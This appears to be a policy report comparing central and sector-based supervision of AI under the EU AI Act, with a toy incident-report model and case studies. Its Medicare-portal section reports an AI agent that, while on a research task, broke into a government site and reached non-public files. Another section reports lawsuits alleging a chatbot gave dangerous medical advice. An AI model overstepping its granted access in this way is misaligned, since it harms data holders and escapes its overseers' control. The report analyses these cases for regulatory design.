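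Test facilities may be more useful to food authorities than sandboxes. FARI (2025), a Brussels AI institute, reads the Act as suggesting that sandboxes should focus mainly on systems that have to meet its requirements, and most food AI does not. A maker of cameras that detect mouldy nuts would therefore have little reason to join a sandbox. It might still want to test its camera at a facility, on nuts with known contamination, and a food inspector could attend and learn how to set up the same check at a packing plant.

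### What a sandbox would have to record

To show that a sandbox builds skill, an authority would have to test its staff as well as the product. It could give them the planted-defect test proposed earlier for device inspectors before a project starts, then again a year later with a different file of similar difficulty. Colleagues outside the project would take both tests too. If the participants went from finding four of ten faults to seven while their colleagues stayed at four, the sandbox would probably explain some of the improvement. Because each group would be small, the authority would have to repeat the comparison several times before trusting the result.

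The authority should also record which tests its own staff ran, which department those staff came from, and whether they still work there two years later. It should separately count tests that officials only watched. It could also note which project prompted each change in guidance or procedure, and every later case in which inspectors used a method from the sandbox on a company that had never taken part. Those later cases matter because supervising such companies is the inspectors' job.

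Britain's aviation regulator already keeps part of such a record for drones, though not for AI. Between October 2024 and March 2026, it collected data on 1,672 drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, totaling more than 350 hours (DroneXL, 2026). It uses the data to write policy, but they don't show whether its staff have become better at judging drones.

These records belong in the annual reports that Article 57 of the AI Act requires authorities to write about their sandboxes. The reports must cover results, incidents and lessons, and the public must be able to read them or their summaries online. The Act doesn't require information about staff skills, but an authority could include it. The authority should also explain why participants leave. Twelve systems entered Spain's sandbox and eleven finished, but the ministry's closing announcement gives no reason why one did not.

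## Which risks each arrangement misses

An inspector who knows how to test a model can use that skill only after noticing a problem. Sector regulators are likely to overlook a fault that causes a few incidents in each of many industries, while a central authority is likely to overlook one that looks wrong only to someone who knows the industry. Both weaknesses depend heavily on who receives which incident reports, so countries could reduce them under any arrangement by sharing the reports.

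### Four kinds of risk

| Kind of risk | Example | Who is likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault visible only in context | A car rolls slowly past a stop sign, as its designers intended | A central authority |
| One fault spread over many sectors | Police, banks and airports all use face recognition that confuses people from one region | Sector regulators |
| A use with no sector regulator | A general chatbot gives medical advice | Sector regulators |
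| A use on the boundary between two regulators | A bank uses the same software for loans and for hiring | Both regulators, if each leaves the case to the other |

A central authority has an advantage with uses that have no sector regulator, because it is responsible for them from the start. Countries that rely on sector regulators can get much of the same benefit from a catch-all rule. The German law makes the federal network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, responsible for every AI system that it doesn't assign to another authority. In its notice on the law, the agency lists AI in education, workers' management and critical infrastructure among its new tasks (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The rule guarantees that people have somewhere to complain, but it doesn't require anyone to look for problems, and most uses outside the high-risk lists carry few duties that the agency could enforce.

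More authorities create more boundaries between their responsibilities. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS also counts 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights, and warns that each authority may interpret the Act differently. The figure of 2,000 probably overstates the problem, since it covers authorities for 38 kinds of product, such as cosmetics and tyre labels, most of which have nothing to do with the high-risk rules. But even 200 authorities would create plenty of boundaries. If one country's authority restricts an AI system and another country objects, the Commission decides who is right. That procedure doesn't help when two authorities each assume that the other is dealing with the case.

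### A toy model of incident reports

Suppose a faulty general-purpose model runs inside products in six sectors and causes, on average, two incident reports a year in each. Each sector regulator opens an investigation once it has five reports. A central authority receives the reports from all six sectors, along with more unrelated ones, so it waits until it has ten. At these rates, the central authority would open an investigation after about ten months, while each sector regulator would take about two and a half years.

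The actual number of reports varies by luck. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare and independent events happen, gives the probability of exactly k reports when the average is λ:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

With an average of two, the probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four reports are 13.5, 27.1, 27.1, 18.0 and 9.0 per cent, which add up to 94.7 per cent. A sector regulator therefore gets five or more reports only about 5 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the six regulators does is

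1 − 0.947⁶ ≈ 0.28.

The central authority expects twelve reports, and gets ten or more 76 per cent of the time.

If the fault affects only one sector and causes six reports there on average, that sector's regulator receives at least five reports 71 per cent of the time. A central authority that watches only the total receives at least ten just 8 per cent of the time.

| Fault | Sector regulators, acting at five reports | Central authority, acting at ten in total | A body that applies both rules to shared reports |
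|---|---|---|---|
| Two expected reports in each of six sectors | 28% | 76% | 76% |
| Six expected reports in one sector | 71% | 8% | 71% |

The body in the last column could be a central authority that sorts its reports by sector, a coordinating body, or six sector regulators using the same database. In this model, sharing data removes nearly all of the difference between the arrangements.

The model assumes that reports are independent, but a news story about one accident often prompts people to report others. It also leaves out severity, though no regulator would wait for five deaths before investigating. It assumes that investigators will find the fault once they look, but whether they do may depend on their sector knowledge or machine-learning skill.

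The most important assumption is that every report names the model inside the product. If only half do, the central authority can link six reports on average instead of twelve, and its chance of acting falls from 76 to 8 per cent. A hospital that reports a fault in its triage software may not know whose model the software runs on.

The thresholds are arbitrary, and unrelated reports could change the result. Suppose each sector also receives one unrelated report a year on average. In years with no fault, at least one sector regulator would open a needless investigation 2 per cent of the time, and the central authority would do so 8 per cent of the time. Raising the central authority's threshold to twelve would reduce its rate to 2 per cent as well. It would then act on the fault spread over six sectors about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the sector regulators, and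 on the fault in one sector 54 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent. The gaps are smaller than before, but the central authority is still more likely to miss the fault in one sector, and the sector regulators are still more likely to miss the fault spread over six.

EU law already provides for some of the shared data. Article 73 of the AI Act requires national authorities to notify the European Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. The Commission wants the reports to reveal risks early, and its draft guidance aims to align them with the OECD's international monitor of AI incidents. But under the Act, medical device makers have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, as do some providers of Annex III systems already subject to an equivalent reporting duty under sector law. If one faulty model injured both hospital patients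 and children playing with toys, the Commission would learn of the children's injuries through Article 73 but not the patients'.

Article 73 also doesn't require anyone to search the pooled reports for patterns. The Commission could assign that job to the AI Office, and the final reporting form should include fields for the underlying model and its version.

### A stop sign and a face

In February 2022 Tesla recalled the Full Self-Driving software in nearly 54,000 American cars because it let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour when it detected nobody nearby. The software was working as Tesla had designed it, and the company knew of no crash or injury, so incident reports would not have revealed the problem. NHTSA knew that drivers must stop completely and that failing to do so causes crashes. It raised the matter with Tesla in January, and the company agreed to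 the recall within weeks.

The United States has no central AI authority, so nobody can show that one would have missed this Tesla function. But a general AI body seems unlikely to have asked about a function that had caused no reported harm. NHTSA wasn't especially quick either, since Tesla had introduced the function in October 2020.

The best-documented case in the other direction is a test of face recognition software by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement institute. The results, published in December 2019, covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. A police force or a bank that uses one supplier's product can't easily tell whether an occasional false match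 is part of a pattern. NIST could see the pattern because it ran the same photographs through every algorithm.

NIST did not rely on incident reports, which is a reason to give any central body a testing budget as well as a database. But NIST is not a regulator and could not order a developer to correct anything. It may therefore take one body to find a fault that spreads across sectors and another to get it repaired.

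### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI AI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government site with data on the country's public health insurance. It reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The agent had been working on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026).

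The Australian government learned of the break-in only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public that month and said nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the company's late disclosure. The agent might have compromised three other government systems, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts showing delays within the government as well.

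A regulator of medicines or medical devices had no reason to look for this break-in, because the agent was not a medical product and nobody was treating patients with it. The portal's operator could in principle have spotted the break-in from its own records, but that takes cybersecurity skill rather than knowledge of health care. A central AI authority would have overseen OpenAI, but it would have learned of the break-in only if the law had required OpenAI to report it or if the authority had inspected the company's records. The case supports requiring developers to report what their agents do, but it is little help in deciding whether the reports should go to one authority or several.

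### A chatbot that gives medical advice

General chatbots answer medical questions every day, although their makers don't sell them as medical devices. In October 2026 eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), their complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

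Attorneys general enforce consumer protection laws in every sector, so they could act without first deciding whether a chatbot is a medical device. The FDA would have had to decide that before it could treat the chatbot like the products on its device list. The suits are some evidence that a body with a general remit can act on a use of AI that falls between sectors. But the attorneys general acted only after the alleged harm, as any body that relies on complaints would.

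A health regulator would still be useful in such a case. An attorney general or an AI engineer can collect the chatbot's answers about chest pain, but a clinician has to judge which ones would have kept a patient at home during a heart attack. If the company then changed the model, the clinician could check the new answers, but an engineer would be better able to tell whether the change had made the chatbot worse at something else, such as questions about drug doses.

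### One bank, two supervisors

A German bank's AI systems can have different supervisors. The law the German government published in July makes the financial supervisor, BaFin, responsible for AI directly connected to a regulated financial activity. That includes credit scoring but not software that selects job applicants, which the network agency supervises. The same software can also have a different supervisor at another firm, because the network agency, rather than BaFin, covers mortgage and insurance brokers.

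The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, wanted the law to drop the word "direct". It was thinking of AI for risk management and internal control, which supports lending without making loans. The Act's preamble cites the rules on risk management and governance in financial law as a reason to put financial supervisors in charge. The states also expected that banks and authorities would repeatedly have to work out who was responsible as the uses of AI changed.

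The federal government refused. In its reply, which the Bundestag printed, it argued that BaFin would have to build expertise far outside finance, and that the risks of recruitment software differ fundamentally from those of credit scoring. It expected most cases to be clear and the authorities to settle the rest quickly. But some cases will be hard. Software that scans traders' messages for market abuse monitors employees, which suggests the network agency should supervise it, but it also helps the bank meet a duty under financial law.

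Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, the banking associations' joint lobby, sided with the states. Its 2026 letter to the Bundestag, *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, argued that a bank manages all its AI under one company-wide risk framework and that BaFin already understands these frameworks. The lobby wanted BaFin to supervise all of a bank's AI and the network agency's centre to keep standards comparable across industries. Banks have an interest in keeping the supervisor they know, but the point about a shared framework is good, because a weakness in it would affect both lending and hiring.

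The toy model can give a rough estimate of how much splitting supervision reduces the chance that a regulator acts. Suppose a bank uses the same program to read loan applicants' payslips and job applicants' CVs, and the program mistakes parental leave for unemployment. Each year this causes an average of three complaints about loans, which go to BaFin, and three about hiring, which go to the network agency. If each regulator acts once it receives five complaints in a year, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one of them acts. A single supervisor that received both kinds of complaint and acted at the same threshold would have a 71 per cent chance of acting.

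But making BaFin responsible for all of a bank's AI would only shift the problem. The network agency would still supervise the same CV reader in shops and factories, so complaints about hiring would reach two authorities instead of one. Dividing supervision either by firm or by use separates some reports that belong together. Germany partly remedies this by requiring BaFin to send the network agency copies of the complaints it receives about AI. Someone at the agency still has to notice that the loan complaints and the hiring complaints concern the same program.

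If BaFin and the network agency disagree about what the Act requires, German law offers no binding way to settle the dispute. *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, contrasts this with data protection, where a European board can decide disputes between supervisory authorities. BaFin has also made clear that it won't check every AI system in every financial firm, according to Fiedler's *KI verlässt das Innovationslabor* (2026). That follows from the law, but it means that a system without a direct link to financial services will go unchecked unless the network agency looks at it.

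### Systems that developers build on their own models

The EU also divides supervision between its AI Office and national authorities. Under the amended Article 75 of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from another company in the same group. It also supervises AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

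The legislators wanted one body to oversee both the model and the systems built on it because these systems reach so many people. But where a sector has its own supervision, they generally left responsibility with the national authority, according to the preamble published by the Council of the European Union. The exceptions cover products under the laws in Annex I, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that financial institutions, police or border authorities provide themselves. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that national authorities supervise these systems instead of the AI Office.

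| AI system | Who supervises its maker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's general chatbot | AI Office | Same company made the model |
| A hiring tool from the same developer | AI Office | Hiring is not an exception |
| A start-up's hiring tool on that developer's model | National authority | Different companies |
| The developer's own diagnostic software, sold as a medical device | National device authority | Annex I product |
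| The developer's own software for running a power grid | National authority for critical infrastructure | Exception |
| A bank's credit scoring on the bank's own model | Financial supervisor | Exception |

Sector regulators therefore keep the systems that need the most sector knowledge, and the AI Office gets those most likely to reach many sectors. The rule roughly follows the lesson of the toy model, but its main weakness is that it can split reports of the same fault between regulators. The two hiring tools may run on the same model and have the same fault, yet the Office would receive reports about one and a national authority would receive reports about the other.

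The Office also has authority only over developers and companies in the same group. A Dutch employer that uses the developer's hiring tool still answers to a national authority for how it uses the tool. Under the Dutch plan, that is the data protection authority (AP). If recruiters read only the first twenty names in the tool's ranking, the AP can act on that, while the Office examines how the tool produced the ranking.

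Normally a provider reports a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to the Office instead, and the Office must pass the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the developer's representative is in Ireland and the tool discriminates against applicants in Utrecht, the report would go to the AI Office and then to an Irish authority, and Article 75 does not require anyone to send it to the Dutch one. The AP might first learn of the incident from a rejected applicant. A duty to inform the country where the harm happened would close this gap with little extra work.

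The EU's own administration faces a legal barrier in supervising AI on the largest platforms. The preamble envisages that authorities may use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, only if the company agrees, and vice versa. This protects companies from having evidence used against them in separate proceedings, but a supervisor could also hold evidence that would complete another supervisor's case and be unable to use it.

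In the EU, the AI Office would usually supervise agents like the one in the Medicare portal. CMS expects difficult questions about the limits of the Office's powers, but thinks the Office supervises an agent when the same company provides both the agent and its model. Even so, the Office might not have heard of a similar break-in any sooner. The duty to report incidents under Article 75 covers only high-risk systems, and an agent doing research probably isn't one. The Act separately requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but a break-in that exposed no personal information and disrupted nothing might not count as serious.

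### Rules without a supervisor

Neither arrangement works where nobody has appointed the supervisor. On 2 August 2026 the Act's transparency rules took effect, including the duty to label published deepfakes. Denmark had not decided which authorities would enforce them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The government had introduced a bill on supervision, but it lapsed with the March election. The ministry planned to reintroduce it as soon as possible in the parliamentary year beginning in October.

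The Future of Life Institute counted Denmark in June among nine states that had named their authorities. The two accounts are consistent if the earlier Danish law covered only some of the Act's rules, and it appears to have dealt mainly with banned practices. CMS wrote that all member states had met the duty to notify their authorities, which the Danish case contradicts. A country can therefore be listed as having authorities while parts of the Act have no supervisor there.

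Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. The AI Office can't fill this gap, because it supervises the companies that make the largest image generators but not a Danish advertiser that uses one. The industry association Dansk Industri argued that companies cannot postpone their own compliance until the next parliamentary year and need an authority that can advise them.

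The gap has since become more serious. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), makers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output as artificial, and new bans on "nudifier" apps and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material took effect the same day. By early December there seemed to be no public report that Denmark had passed the new supervision bill. The existing Danish law probably covers the new bans, since they are in the same article as the old ones, but it leaves no clear supervisor for deepfake labelling.

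A missing law weakens the supervision of products less than that of other uses. Denmark's medicines agency can act against a dangerous diagnostic program under medical device law even without a role under the AI Act. A country that relies on a new central authority has no such fallback for that authority's tasks until the law creating it takes effect, which in Poland happened only in August. Under either arrangement, little sector law covers uses such as hiring and deepfakes, so a country has to appoint a supervisor for them first. Denmark has until December 2027, when the high-risk rules for hiring begin, to appoint one for that use.
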